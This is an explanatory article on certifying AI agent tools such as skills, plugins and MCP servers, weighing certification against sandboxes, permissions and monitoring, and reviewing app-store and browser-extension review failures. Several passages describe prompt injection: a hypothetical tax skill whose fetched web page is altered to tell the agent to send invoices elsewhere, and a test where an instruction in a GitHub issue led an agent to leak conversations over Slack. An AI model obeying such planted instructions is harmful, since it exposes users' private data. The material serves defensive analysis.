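# Third-party safety certificates for AI tools, and what happens when the certifier fails

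## What a certificate for an AI tool can claim

A third-party safety certificate for an AI tool is a statement about the tool, or about the company that publishes it, from an organisation that neither built the tool nor uses it. It can be a badge in an online directory, the result of an automated scan, a digital signature or an auditor's report. Demand for these certificates has grown with AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with software tools. Many of those tools come from strangers, and few people read a tool's code before installing it. An agent may also have access to its user's files, email and company accounts.

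Browsers have used certificates since the 1990s to check which website they have reached, app stores review programs before listing them, and companies buy security audits to show to customers. The makers of AI tools have borrowed from all three practices, and the terms have become less precise. "Verified" beside a tool's name might mean that someone read the code, or only that the publisher controls a certain account on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code.

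### The tools and what they can reach

A *skill* is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. According to *Agent Skills*, Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, the agent loads a skill in stages. At startup it reads only each skill's name and description. When a request seems to match a description, the model opens the main instruction file, SKILL.md, and follows it. If the instructions call for a script, the agent runs it and passes only the output to the model, so the model acts on the result without having seen the code.

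What a skill can access depends on where it runs. Skills that developers use through Anthropic's API, which lets other programs call the model, run in an isolated container with no network connection. Skills in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, have the same network access as any other program on the user's computer.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a user who installs a skill reads and approves only what its author has declared, but the approval gives the skill access to everything the agent can do, in every later session. This is because nothing in the specification confines a skill to its declaration. An author may list the tools a skill needs in an optional field, which Claude Code applies but Anthropic's kit for building other agents ignores. The plugins that OpenAI offered for ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 were more restricted. Each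 ran on its provider's server and could perform only the operations in a manifest that had to pass review. A certifier could read that manifest to learn every operation the model could call through the plugin, but has no equivalent list for a skill.

Today, a *plugin* is an installable bundle. One for Claude Code may contain skills, additional agents, connections to outside tool servers, and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. The software company Red Hat (2026) points out in a guide for plugin authors that a session-start hook runs before the user has typed anything, and that a malicious one could read cloud passwords and send them elsewhere. Plugins also change after installation. By default, Anthropic automatically updates plugins from most of its official marketplaces, but not those from third-party marketplaces.

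An *MCP server* is a program that provides tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. According to Red Hat, the agent's software first sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and the input values for it. The software then forwards these to the server and returns the result to the model. A local server runs on the user's machine with the privileges of the program that started it. A remote server runs on its operator's machine, and the operator can change it at any time without sending the user a new file.

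The Model Context Protocol specification classes such tools as arbitrary code execution and calls for matching caution. The tools also get access to users' accounts. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), gives the example of the GitHub server. Users grant it blanket permission, so its tools may be able to read and write in every repository those users own, including private ones. The NSA also warns that an operator can often change what an approved server does without asking the user again.

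A *hosted model* is a language model that runs on its provider's computers and answers requests over the internet. The agent's software sends it the user's request, the text of any active skill, the list of tools and the results they return. The model cannot open the user's disk directly, but it chooses each tool call, so in practice it directs what the tools do with anything they can access. The provider can replace the model without changing its name, and the user has no copy of either version and so cannot compare their files.

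### Certifier, subject, relying party and scope

An *attestation* is a statement, often signed, that something is true of a tool, model or company. The *certifier*, or issuer, makes such a statement about someone else's product. The *subject* is the thing or organisation the statement is about. The *relying party* is whoever acts on the statement: a person, a company, or an agent that installs tools on its own. The *scope* covers what the certifier examined, the version, the standard used and the date.

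ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines a first-party check as one done by a product's provider, a second-party check as one done by someone with a user's interest in the product, and a third-party check as one done by a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. A consultant who audits a company on its behalf and under its control still counts as the first party. A marketplace that scans strangers' plugins is independent of the plugins' developers, but it also gains from a well-stocked catalogue, which is a reason for caution when it calls a tool safe. According to a note to the ISO definition of attestation, which the European data-sharing project Gaia-X reproduces in its *Attestation*, the statement alone provides no contractual or legal guarantee.

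Badges usually omit the scope. Someone else can check and contradict a statement like "Version 2.3, scanned for malicious content on 4 November 2026, nothing found", but can't do the same with the word "safe" alone.

### Hashes, signatures and certificate chains

Some of a certifier's claims rest on cryptography. The simplest tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one. A certifier who has reviewed a skill can therefore publish the hash *h* of the whole package. The user computes *H(package)* for the downloaded copy, and if it matches *h*, the user has the same bytes the certifier reviewed.

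*Pinning* fixes an installation to one exact version. Anthropic runs a community marketplace for Claude Code in which every third-party plugin has passed automated screening, and the catalogue pins each one to a specific commit, a recorded state of its code identified by a hash. Red Hat's guide is therefore too sweeping when it describes Claude Code's plugin system as having no central vetting and no pinning. A hash covers only the bytes it was computed from, so it doesn't cover what a skill downloads later or what a remote server returns.

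A bare hash also does not show who published it, since an intruder who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash beside it. Digital signatures address this with two linked keys that the publisher generates, a private key *sk* that stays secret and a public key *pk* that anyone may have. To sign a package *m*, the publisher computes a signature *s = Sign(sk, H(m))*. Anyone can then run *Verify(pk, H(m), s)*, which succeeds only if someone with *sk*, either the publisher or a thief who copied the key, signed exactly those bytes.

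There remains the matter of whose key *pk* is. On the web the answer comes from a certificate, a small file that contains a website's name, its public key, a start and end date, and the signature of a *certificate authority* (CA), an organisation that browsers trust to vouch for which key belongs to which site. When a browser connects to a site, it works through a chain:

1. The site sends its own certificate and, usually, that of an intermediate CA. The browser checks the name and the dates.
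2. With the intermediate's public key, the browser verifies the signature on the site's certificate.
3. With the public key of a root CA, it verifies the signature on the intermediate's certificate.
4. It looks for that root CA in a list that came with the browser or the operating system.
5. The site proves that it holds the private key by signing data from the current connection.

The list in step 4 belongs to a *root program*, the rules a browser or operating system maker uses to decide which CAs to trust. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each run one. On his blog Unmitigated Risk, the security practitioner Ryan Hurst distinguishes the set of signatures, which software can check, from the hierarchy of accountability, which explains why people accept those signatures and when they stop accepting them. With few exceptions, any CA on the list can vouch for any website, so a break-in at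 one CA can endanger sites that never dealt with it.

For an ordinary certificate, the CA checks only that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by having them place a particular code at a particular address on the site. According to Hurst, a certificate for a payments domain shows that whoever controls the domain has authenticated, but not whether they are an approved vendor.

Software publishers use the same system with some changes. Sigstore, a free signing service that Red Hat's guide recommends, has its own CA. It issues short-lived certificates that name the identity the publisher logged in with, so there is no long-lived key to steal. Sigstore also records every signature in a *transparency log*, a public record that its operator can only add to. Publishers can find signatures that somebody else made in their name only if they search the log.

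### Four claims that a badge can blur

A certificate for an AI tool may stand for any of four claims: that a named party published the tool, that its files are unaltered, that an examination found no harm, or that the company publishing it follows sound procedures. None of these claims implies the next, though it is easy to take each as evidence for the one after it.

The official registry of Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers verifies only the publisher. It ties each server's name to a GitHub account or web domain that the publisher has proved they control, and leaves code scanning to others. The registry links to code hosted on other sites, so a genuine name can lead to the wrong files. NIST's *CVE-2026-45781 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes one case. Before version 1.7.9, the registry skipped its ownership check on container images,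 a common way of packaging programs, whenever the site hosting the image returned a "too many requests" error. Any logged-in publisher could then attach their own verified name to an image they did not control.

A verified identity is not evidence of good conduct either. For "extended validation" web certificates, certificate authorities check a company's legal identity as well as its domain. But an early edition of the rules for these certificates, quoted by the security firm LevelBlue, disclaims any assurance that the company is honest, obeys the law or is "safe" to do business with.

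A file can be harmful from the start, even if nobody alters it later. Harness, a vendor of software-delivery tools, describes a 2026 worm called ChainDrop, which spread through npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Some of its malicious packages carried valid provenance, a signed record of which system built a package, because the publisher's authorised build system had built them. Checking that record would not have warned a user about the worm.

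An examination goes further because a person or program has looked at the tool's contents. Anthropic offers business customers a scanner that marks each uploaded skill or plugin as pass, warn or fail. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* says a pass means that the scan found no sign of deliberate misuse. It adds that a pass doesn't guarantee safety and that MCP servers aren't scanned. Anthropic also gives some plugins in its public directory an "Anthropic Verified" badge after an additional review for quality and safety, but still advises users to install only from developers they trust. Neither result is much evidence about the company behind the tool. A firm can release a harmless skill while keeping its publishing password in a shared document, where someone could find it and use it to publish a harmful one.

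Buyers usually ask for one of two documents about the company's procedures. A *SOC 2 report* is an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

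An *ISO 27001 certificate* states that an organisation's information security management system meets the ISO 27001 international standard. Such a system is a set of policies and routines for finding and treating security risks. An outside certification body issues the certificate after an audit, since ISO does not issue certificates itself. The stated scope may be the whole organisation or a single department.

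Both documents concern the organisation, and an auditor can complete either without examining the tool a user is about to install. Hurst adds that the accountants who do these assessments are rarely security specialists, and that they check a sample of evidence from the company paying them.

### One skill with all four marks

In a hypothetical example, a company called Marlow offers a skill called Ledger Tidy 2.3. It reads the invoices in a folder, adds the right tax and writes the totals to a spreadsheet. Its listing shows four marks, all true.

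| Mark | What the user learns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Verified publisher | The publisher controls Marlow's web domain | Whether Marlow is honest or competent |
| Valid signature | The package is byte for byte what someone signed with Marlow's key | Whether that someone was Marlow, and whether the contents are safe |
| Clean scan, version 2.3, 4 November | The scanner found no sign of malice in the files | Honest mistakes, missed attacks, anything outside the files |
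| SOC 2 Type 2, January to June | In the accountant's opinion, the controls on Marlow's payroll service worked in those months | Whether the same controls cover the skill, or still work |

Suppose SKILL.md contains an instruction to fetch current tax rates from a page on Marlow's website. On 4 November the page holds tax rates. In December an intruder adds an instruction to send the invoice folder to another address "for validation", and the agent, which reads the page as part of its task, may comply. Marlow is still the publisher, the signature still verifies, the scan result was correct for the files scanned, and the accountant was right about the payroll service. Anthropic specifically warns that a trustworthy skill can become harmful when the outside material it depends on changes.

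The damage can happen without an intruder. If Ledger Tidy's script removes duplicates by file name, and two suppliers both send a file called invoice.pdf, the script deletes one of the invoices. The scanner checks for malicious code, so it isn't designed to catch a bug like this.

The scanner may also have missed something. According to Red Hat's guide, three lines of instructions to steal data read like the rest of a thorough 200-line skill, because they are ordinary prose and tools that analyse code have no code to examine. A language model that reads the skill, as Anthropic's scanner does, might notice them. But it has to judge whether a tax skill has a good reason to contact an outside address, and Ledger Tidy has one.

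How much harm the December attack does depends on where the user runs the skill, which none of the marks records. Anthropic's API runs the skill in a container with no network connection, so it cannot fetch the altered page or send the invoices anywhere. In Claude Code, where the skill has network access and can reach the user's files, it may be able to do both.

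## Deciding whether third-party certification is worth having

A container with no network connection would have protected Ledger Tidy's users better than the four true marks on its listing. Certification competes with such defences for money and attention. A certifier looks for bad tools before anyone installs them, while most alternatives limit or monitor what a tool does once installed.

### The case for certifying

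Most people who install a skill cannot judge whether it is safe. According to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026), they are often ordinary employees rather than developers, and the skills run with access to company data and login details. Specialists also have trouble keeping up. ESET had scanned 60,000 distinct skills in March 2026 and almost 900,000 by May, according to its *Threat Report H1 2026* (2026).

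Sharing a review also saves a lot of work. If a competent review takes two hours and 1,000 companies want the same skill, separate reviews take 2,000 hours in total. A certifier could spend 20 hours on the skill, ten times as long as any one company would, and still save 99% of that time.

Good publishers benefit as well, for a reason the economist Akerlof (1970) worked out for used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"*. Suppose the quality *x* of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car is worth more to the buyer. At a price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer who can't tell the cars apart expects one worth 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, and refuses to pay *p*. Lowering the price makes the better cars leave the market and the average fall again, so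 in this example no cars are sold.

Many skills are free, but users still give them access to files and accounts. If users judge every skill by the average, a careful publisher gets no more access or installations than a careless one. The problem may be worse than with cars, because a car's owner learns its faults by driving it, while someone whose skill secretly copied a password may never connect the theft with the skill. Reputation, one of Akerlof's remedies, works poorly when customers don't know they have been harmed.

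*A Security Market for Lemons* (Schneier, 2007) describes Secustick, a USB stick whose maker advertised approval by French intelligence. The website Tweakers.net tested the stick and found that it did not encrypt the data at all. Secustick then seems to have disappeared from sale, so one competent examination protected many buyers who could not have tested the stick themselves.

Some experimental evidence suggests that even an incomplete label helps people choose. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had 330 people make 30 decisions each about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw a label with an accuracy score that exposed two thirds of the bad systems, while the other third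 scored as high as the good ones. These participants chose bad systems less often, and they earned significantly more when three or six of the ten systems were bad, but not when nine were.

### The case against

A badge can mislead people even when it is accurate. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 skills in *Beyond Maliciousness* and scored each one separately for malicious intent and for exposure, meaning how much damage the skill could do with the agent's access. Of the skills with high or critical exposure, 1,306 showed no malicious intent and 315 did. A "no malice found" badge would be correct on all 1,306, but a user could easily read it as "low risk". Intent and exposure are plainly different questions, though the counts come from a scanner that belongs to the company where several of the researchers work, and nobody outside has evaluated it.

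Approval can also be a bad sign. In a survey of the economics of information security, Anderson and Moore point to evaluation schemes run so poorly that a buyer would get better security from a product picked at random than from an approved one.

Companies that rely on the same certifier share its mistakes. Suppose 1,000 companies each review a malicious skill, with a 10% chance of missing the attack. If their errors are independent, about 100 companies install it. If they all rely on one certifier with the same miss rate, there is a 90% chance that none of them installs it and a 10% chance that all of them do. The expected number of victims is the same, but an attacker has to fool only one reviewer to reach all 1,000 companies. In practice, many companies would buy the same scanner, so their errors would be less independent than this example assumes.

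Attackers can also keep resubmitting. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, simulated a registry that admits only skills that improve an agent's results. When the registry judged each attempt on its own, a useless skill submitted 20 times got in 42.4% of the time. Spreading one error allowance over all of a skill's attempts cut this to 2.4%. The simulation tested usefulness, not safety, but a safety review has the same weakness if small edits can change the verdict. If a malicious skill had an independent 10% chance of passing on each attempt, it would be more likely than not to have been admitted after seven attempts.

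The cost is hardest on small publishers. A $5,000 audit costs ten cents per user for a publisher with 50,000 users, and $100 per user for one with 50. The median publisher in Pandey and colleagues' sample had only one skill, so few could spread the cost over several. Automated exams are much cheaper (each of Chettupalli and Dingari's live studies cost under $10), but as Schneier points out, thorough security testing is expensive and slow, and the vendor has often released a new version by the time the testers finish.

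Whoever runs the scheme also gains power over the market. Akerlof warned in 1970 that institutions that deal with uncertain quality tend to concentrate power, "with ill consequences of their own". A certifier of AI skills has to decide what counts as malicious. ESET counts some skills that run attack tools, although authorised security testers use the same tools legitimately. Such tools accounted for roughly a third of the skills with any sign of a threat in Pandey and colleagues' sample. If a marketplace hides skills without a badge, the certifier's view of attack tools becomes a rule for everyone who uses that marketplace. The certifier may also have commercial reasons to be stricter with some publishers than others.

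Akerlof's argument is not enough to justify making certification compulsory. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger modelled markets where buyers know less than sellers and concluded that a minimum quality standard may or may not leave society better off.

### What the alternatives can and cannot do

The closest substitute for third-party certification is an organisation's own list of approved tools. Li and colleagues advise companies to treat skills like open-source software by keeping an inventory, reviewing each skill before installation, monitoring for changes and planning how to respond to a compromise. A company's own reviewers know things that an outsider doesn't, such as which accountant may receive the invoices. But they have to detect the same hidden instructions that a certifier would, usually with less time, and a household or a five-person firm may have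 no reviewer.

*Sandboxing* means running a tool in an environment where it can access only what someone has explicitly allowed. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes how the agent system IronClaw sandboxes tools so that they can open only the workspace folder and contact only listed web addresses. This protects against tools the agent calls directly, but not those it reaches through an MCP server. A sandbox can block only the effects that pass through it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that sandboxes also need upkeep, since each new capability must be configured. And a skill that emails invoices needs permission to read invoices and send email, which is enough to steal them.

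Narrow permissions give finer control over what a skill can do. *SkillGuard* (2026) proposes a design in which a skill declares its capabilities, the user or system grants some of them, and the software checks every use against the grant. By contrast, in at least one major agent, the optional tool list in today's skill format removes confirmation prompts for the listed tools without blocking any others. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills whose headers Pandey and colleagues could read had such a list, and 59% of those lists understated what the skill could do.

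Even well-enforced permissions can allow actions that are harmful in combination. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes a test in which an agent could read past conversations and send Slack messages. An instruction planted in a GitHub issue told it to send what it had read to a recipient chosen by the attacker. The agent's permissions covered both actions, but the user had never agreed to that transfer. *SkillScope* (2026) therefore proposes checking whether each sensitive action is necessary for the user's current task. This is harder to judge than whether a skill is malicious, and a certifier can't judge it in advance.

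Asking the user each time is a weak safeguard. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands are probably harmless, but people also stop reading. The website Hyrax reports an Anthropic test in which people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic check stopped 89%. People who had already answered 50 or more prompts stopped about 5%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the automatic check, but the gap is very wide.

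Such a check is one form of *run-time monitoring*, in which software watches the agent's actions and blocks or reports suspicious ones. It can catch a skill that was harmless when reviewed but changed later. But a monitor that reports an email only after the agent has sent it is too late to stop it, and one that blocks too much stops useful work. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared eleven defences for agents and found that none gave complete protection. Most of those for general-purpose agents assume that the tools are trustworthy. Defences that check tool calls also miss manipulation that involves no forbidden action. For instance, a shopping skill could praise one seller's products until the agent recommends them.

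None of the technical controls helps a user choose which of two invoice skills to install. A certifier can help with that choice and could also make the controls easier to set up. Pandey and colleagues suggest that an independent assessor could list what a particular version of a skill can reach, with evidence for each item. A company could use the list to decide what to allow. The researchers have not built or tested such a service.

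### How much a review changes the odds

The value of an approval depends on how common malicious skills are and how often the reviewer approves malicious skills or rejects benign ones. ESET classed a little over 3,000 of its 900,000 skills as malicious, or about 1 in 300. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly rejects 5% of benign ones. These rates are assumptions, but *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors and found similar rates for the best one, which missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of benign ones.

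Applied to ESET's collection, the calculation runs as follows:

- Of 3,000 malicious skills, the reviewer rejects 2,700 and approves 300.
- Of 897,000 good skills, the reviewer rejects 44,850 and approves 852,150.
- The approved list holds 852,450 skills, of which 300 are malicious, or about 1 in 2,840.

The review makes a randomly chosen skill about 9.5 times less likely to be malicious. But 94% of the skills it rejects, nearly 45,000, are harmless. This is a serious problem for small publishers who don't have time to appeal.

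In general, let *b* be the share of skills that are malicious, *d* the share of malicious skills that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of good skills that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Then

P(malicious | approved) = *b*(1 − *d*) / [*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)].

When malicious skills are rare, review reduces risk by a factor of about (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*), where *f* is the false-rejection rate and *d* is the detection rate. If attackers learn to evade the review and detection drops to 5%, the reviewer rejects good and bad skills at the same rate. The approved list is then as risky as the original collection, at 1 in 300, and the badge carries no information. If detection falls below the false-rejection rate, approved skills are riskier than random ones, as in the schemes that Anderson and Moore describe.

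| Malicious before review | Caught (assumed) | Good skills rejected (assumed) | Malicious among approved | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300 | 90% | 5% | 1 in 2,840 | 9.5 times |
| 1 in 300 | 50% | 5% | 1 in 569 | 1.9 times |
| 1 in 300 | 5% | 5% | 1 in 300 | None |
| 1 in 31 | 90% | 5% | 1 in 282 | 9.2 times |

The last row starts from Pandey and colleagues' sample, in which their scanner flagged 206 of 6,309 skills as malicious. They left out the most popular skills and those that nobody used, so their rate isn't directly comparable with ESET's. But if their rate is closer to the true one, even a well-reviewed list would be about as risky as ESET's unreviewed collection. Both counts also weight every skill equally, although one malicious skill with a million users matters far more than a thousand malicious skills that nobody uses.

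The safety benefit of certification disappears if the badge makes people install about 9.5 times as many skills, although they may still gain from the useful ones. If 1 in 300 unreviewed skills is malicious, someone who installs 10 can expect 0.033 malicious ones, about the same number as someone who installs 95 approved skills at a rate of 1 in 2,840. If people also give approved skills more access, so that each malicious one does twice the damage, the benefit disappears when they install about 4.7 times as many.

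It is unclear whether badges have that effect. In Erlei and colleagues' experiment, the partial label did not significantly change how often people used an AI system. But participants had only 30 decisions and already handed between a third and three fifths of them to the AI, so their use could have tripled at most. They also learned after each decision whether the answer was right, whereas people whose data is stolen usually don't find out.

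### When certification is the better choice

Certification is likely to beat the alternatives, or to be worth adding to them, when the following conditions hold:

1. **The review still works against people trying to pass it.** Testers can submit new malicious skills designed to evade the reviewer, including repeated attempts, and measure *d* and *f*. If (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*) is close to 1, the scheme isn't worth its cost.
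2. **The badge changes behaviour less than it improves the odds.** A marketplace can show badges to some users and not to others, then compare how many tools they install and how much access they grant. The increase in installations, multiplied by any increase in damage per malicious tool, has to stay below (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*).
3. **The tool needs access that a sandbox cannot withhold.** If a skill does its job with one folder and no network, confining it is the better defence. The case for certifying is stronger for tools that have to read private data and also send messages.
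4. **Many users need the same question answered.** One examination can establish for everyone whether a package steals passwords. Whether a particular invoice may go to a particular address depends on the company, and its own list or permissions will handle that better.
5. **The verdict stays attached to what users run.** Investigators can check how often installed tools differ from the version that the certifier examined, and how many users keep running a tool after the certifier withdraws approval.
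6. **The certifier's own failures do less harm than its reviews prevent.** The comparison should count everyone who installs a malicious tool because of a stolen signing key or a careless approval, since a single failure of that kind could outweigh years of correct rejections.

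## What app and extension store review has let through

Apple and Google have been approving other developers' software for well over a decade, and several kinds of failure have come to light in that time. Most of them could also happen in a certification scheme for AI tools.

### How the stores review software

Most stores begin their review with automated analysis. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app in Google Play, its Android app store, and checks apps again after publication. Human reviewers then look at what the software flags. Apple and Google also screen developers. In 2025 Apple rejected more than 138,000 developer enrolments and closed 193,000 accounts over fraud concerns, according to its report *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026).

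Extensions, small programs that add features to a browser, go through a similar process. Google's *Chrome Web Store review process* explains that reviewers look more closely at new developers, large code changes and requests for dangerous permissions. Reviewers must verify that an extension needs each permission it requests, and publishers may not deliberately make their code hard to read. New versions also go through review, always by software and sometimes by people as well, according to Google's *Check on your review status*.

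Apple runs a lighter check, called *notarisation*, on Mac apps that developers distribute outside its store. The developer uploads the finished app, Apple scans it for malicious content, and macOS blocks apps that lack Apple's approval. Malwarebytes' *Apple’s notarization process fails to protect* describes the scan as entirely automated.

Google introduced two badges in *Find great extensions with new Chrome Web Store badges*. Its staff awarded "Featured" by hand to extensions with good design, a clear store page, up-to-date programming methods and respect for users' privacy. "Established Publisher" went to developers who had verified their identity and kept a good record with Google.

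Google grants the publisher badge automatically, and nearly 75% of extensions now have it, according to Google's *Discovery on the Chrome Web Store*. A missing badge is therefore only a mild warning. Even if every malicious extension lacked the badge, an extension without it would be at most four times as likely to be malicious as the average extension.

Google announced in August 2026 that it would end the other badge, "Featured", later that year, saying that higher standards for all extensions had made it less meaningful (Bay, 2026, *Chrome Web Store updates*). Google wants users to rely on ratings instead.

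### What the published figures leave out

Apple reviewed more than 9.1 million app submissions in 2025 and rejected over 2 million, or about 22%. The rejections included more than 443,000 for privacy violations, 371,000 for spam, copying or misleading users, and 22,000 for hidden or undocumented features. Google stopped more than 1.75 million apps that broke its policies from reaching Google Play and banned over 80,000 developer accounts.

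These figures count what reviewers caught, and neither company estimates what its reviewers missed. Google would report the same 1.75 million blocked apps whether its review caught 99% of the apps that break its rules and missed about 18,000, or caught 90% and missed about 194,000.

Trends are just as hard to interpret. Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps* reports that the number of blocked apps fell from 2.36 million in 2024 to 1.75 million the next year, which Google attributes to deterrence. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* reports that bans on developer accounts fell even faster, from 333,000 in 2023 to 158,000 in 2024 and 80,000 the next year. Fewer bad developers may be trying, but worse detection would also make these numbers fall.

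Apple reports that in 2025 it removed nearly 59,000 apps whose developers had altered them to commit financial fraud after they passed review as, for example, puzzles or calculators. It doesn't report how long those apps were available or how many people used them.

Outsiders could measure the miss rate by submitting harmless test malware, but Apple may revoke their developer accounts. In 2011, Charlie Miller got a proof-of-concept app into the App Store and told Apple, which revoked his account. Thomas Reed, who recounts this for Malwarebytes, had considered testing notarisation himself, but that risk put him off.

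### A tampered compiler

In 2015, some developers unknowingly put malicious code into their iPhone apps by building them with altered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming software. The Xcode installer was nearly 3 GB and often downloaded slowly in China, so they had used copies from a file-sharing service run by Baidu. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* describes the altered copies, which included a malicious version of CoreServices, a component that almost all complex iPhone apps use.

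The attacker also changed the settings of the linker, the program that joins the parts of an app together, so that it added the malicious file to every app. Palo Alto Networks' *More Details on the XcodeGhost Malware and Affected iOS Apps* notes that this change appeared in Xcode's logs but not in its normal interface. Developers would not have found the malicious file by reading their own source code.

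The App Store presented these apps as the work of known publishers and as having passed Apple's review. The publishers had passed the identity check honestly, and WeChat, one of the infected apps, did come from its real developer. Apple's code review missed the malware, and Palo Alto Networks thinks this was because the malware did so little. It sent details such as the app's name, the device's type and the user's country and language to a server whose address resembled that of a crash-reporting service.

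Chinese developers reported the malware on the social network Sina Weibo on 16 September 2015, and researchers at Alibaba analysed it and named it XcodeGhost. The altered installers had been circulating since March. Apple began removing infected apps on 18 September, but Palo Alto Networks still found some in the store three days later.

Early counts of infected apps ranged from 39 to 3,418. Apple's figures became public only years later, in its court case against the games company Epic. Vice's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack* quotes internal emails that put the total at 128 million customers and more than 2,500 apps. Those customers had downloaded an infected app, but the harm seems to have been much smaller. Apple said it had no information that anyone had used the malware maliciously. Palo Alto Networks withdrew its first report that XcodeGhost could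 steal iCloud passwords, though it added that changing a few lines of code would have made this possible.

The developers could have caught the problem by verifying the signatures on the altered installers. When Palo Alto Networks did so, it found the extra files immediately. Apple's review covered the finished apps but not the tools used to build them.

### Extensions that changed after approval

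Attackers have exploited the good records of browser extension publishers. In July 2025 Koi Security, which sells software for screening add-ons, reported on a colour picker for Chrome with a Google badge, more than 100,000 installs and over 800 reviews. The extension worked as a colour picker, but it also sent the address of every page the user visited to a remote server, which could redirect the browser. Koi found the same behaviour in 18 extensions for Chrome and Microsoft Edge, with 2.3 million users between them, and named the campaign RedDirection. Several of the 18 had badges or featured placement.

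According to Koi, the extensions contained no malicious code at first, in some cases for years. The harmful code arrived in updates, which the browsers installed automatically. Any badge Google or Microsoft awarded before then could have been correct at the time. Koi doesn't date the updates, so how long they went unnoticed is unclear.

The timing is clearer for ShadyPanda, another campaign that Koi uncovered. The Hacker News (2025) reports that five extensions, three of which had operated legitimately for years, received a malicious update in mid-2024. Google had featured and verified one of them, Clean Master. After the update, each extension contacted a server every hour and ran whatever code it sent back, with full access to the browser. If someone opened the browser's developer tools, the code switched to harmless behaviour. Koi published its report on 1 December 2025, according to the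 malware catalogue Malpedia, so the update had been out for about 17 months.

Of the 4.3 million installs that headlines reported as ShadyPanda's victims, only about 300,000 were of the five extensions that became malicious. The other 4 million or so were of five Edge extensions that recorded users' browsing and searches, from the same publisher. The Hacker News reports that the attackers may have inflated the install counts to make the extensions look more trustworthy.

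Google's documentation describes reviews of new versions and periodic reviews of published extensions, which contradicts Koi's conclusion that stores stop monitoring extensions after the initial review. If those procedures were already in force in 2024, Google missed at least one chance to catch the update. That would be more worrying than a lack of later reviews, which a store could fix by adding them.

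The colour picker case also casts doubt on Google's plan to make ratings the main sign of quality. The extension kept working after it turned malicious, so its users had little reason to complain. Google's ratings will now give more weight to recent reviews, which helps when an extension visibly gets worse but won't help much against spyware that users don't notice.

### Malware with Apple's approval

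When Apple notarises software, it claims only to have checked it for malicious components, which is a narrower claim than a badge makes. On 28 August 2020 a Twitter user, Peter Dantini, noticed that a website was redirecting visitors to a fake Flash update. The site's address was easy to confuse with that of Homebrew, a popular tool for programmers. Patrick Wardle, a Mac security researcher who runs the site Objective-See, found that the update contained Shlayer, which installs unwanted advertising software, and that Apple had notarised the update. Wardle knew of no earlier case of Apple notarising malicious code.

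Shlayer was possibly the most common malware on Macs at the time. The attackers had hidden an encrypted program at the end of an image file, and the installer extracted and ran it. In SC Magazine's *Apple notarization process, meant to protect, approved Shlayer malware*, Reed considers two explanations for the approval. Either Apple's scan could detect Shlayer and the attackers evaded it with trivial changes, or the scan could not detect malware that had been around for a couple of years.

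Apple revoked the developers' certificates the same day, after Wardle reported them. By 30 August the site was serving nearly identical malware that Apple had notarised under another developer's name. The attackers had signed it on the afternoon of the 28th. Nobody outside Apple knows how long the first copies had been in circulation.

A scan can also fail because the harmful part isn't in the file. *From ClickFix to code signed* (Xhaflaire, 2025) describes a notarised app that posed as a messaging program. After confirming that it was online, the app downloaded and ran a script that steals data. Apple had scanned only the app. The security company Jamf, where Xhaflaire works, noticed the malware when one of its detection rules flagged a disguised script running on a Mac. By then, some samples had triggered only one antivirus engine on VirusTotal, a site that checks files with many engines.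 Apple revoked the certificate after Jamf reported it.

This has continued in 2026 with CrashStealer, another data-stealing program that spread through a notarised app, according to MacRumors' *CrashStealer Malware Impersonates Apple Tool to Steal Mac Passwords and Crypto* (2026). Xhaflaire's *CrashStealer* (2026) reports that Jamf saw a sample in early May and found it in active use by early July. In August Apple updated XProtect, the malware scanner built into macOS, to check how programs behave as well as what they contain. The Eclectic Light Company's *Notarization* notes that only some Macs get this protection.

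### The case for the stores

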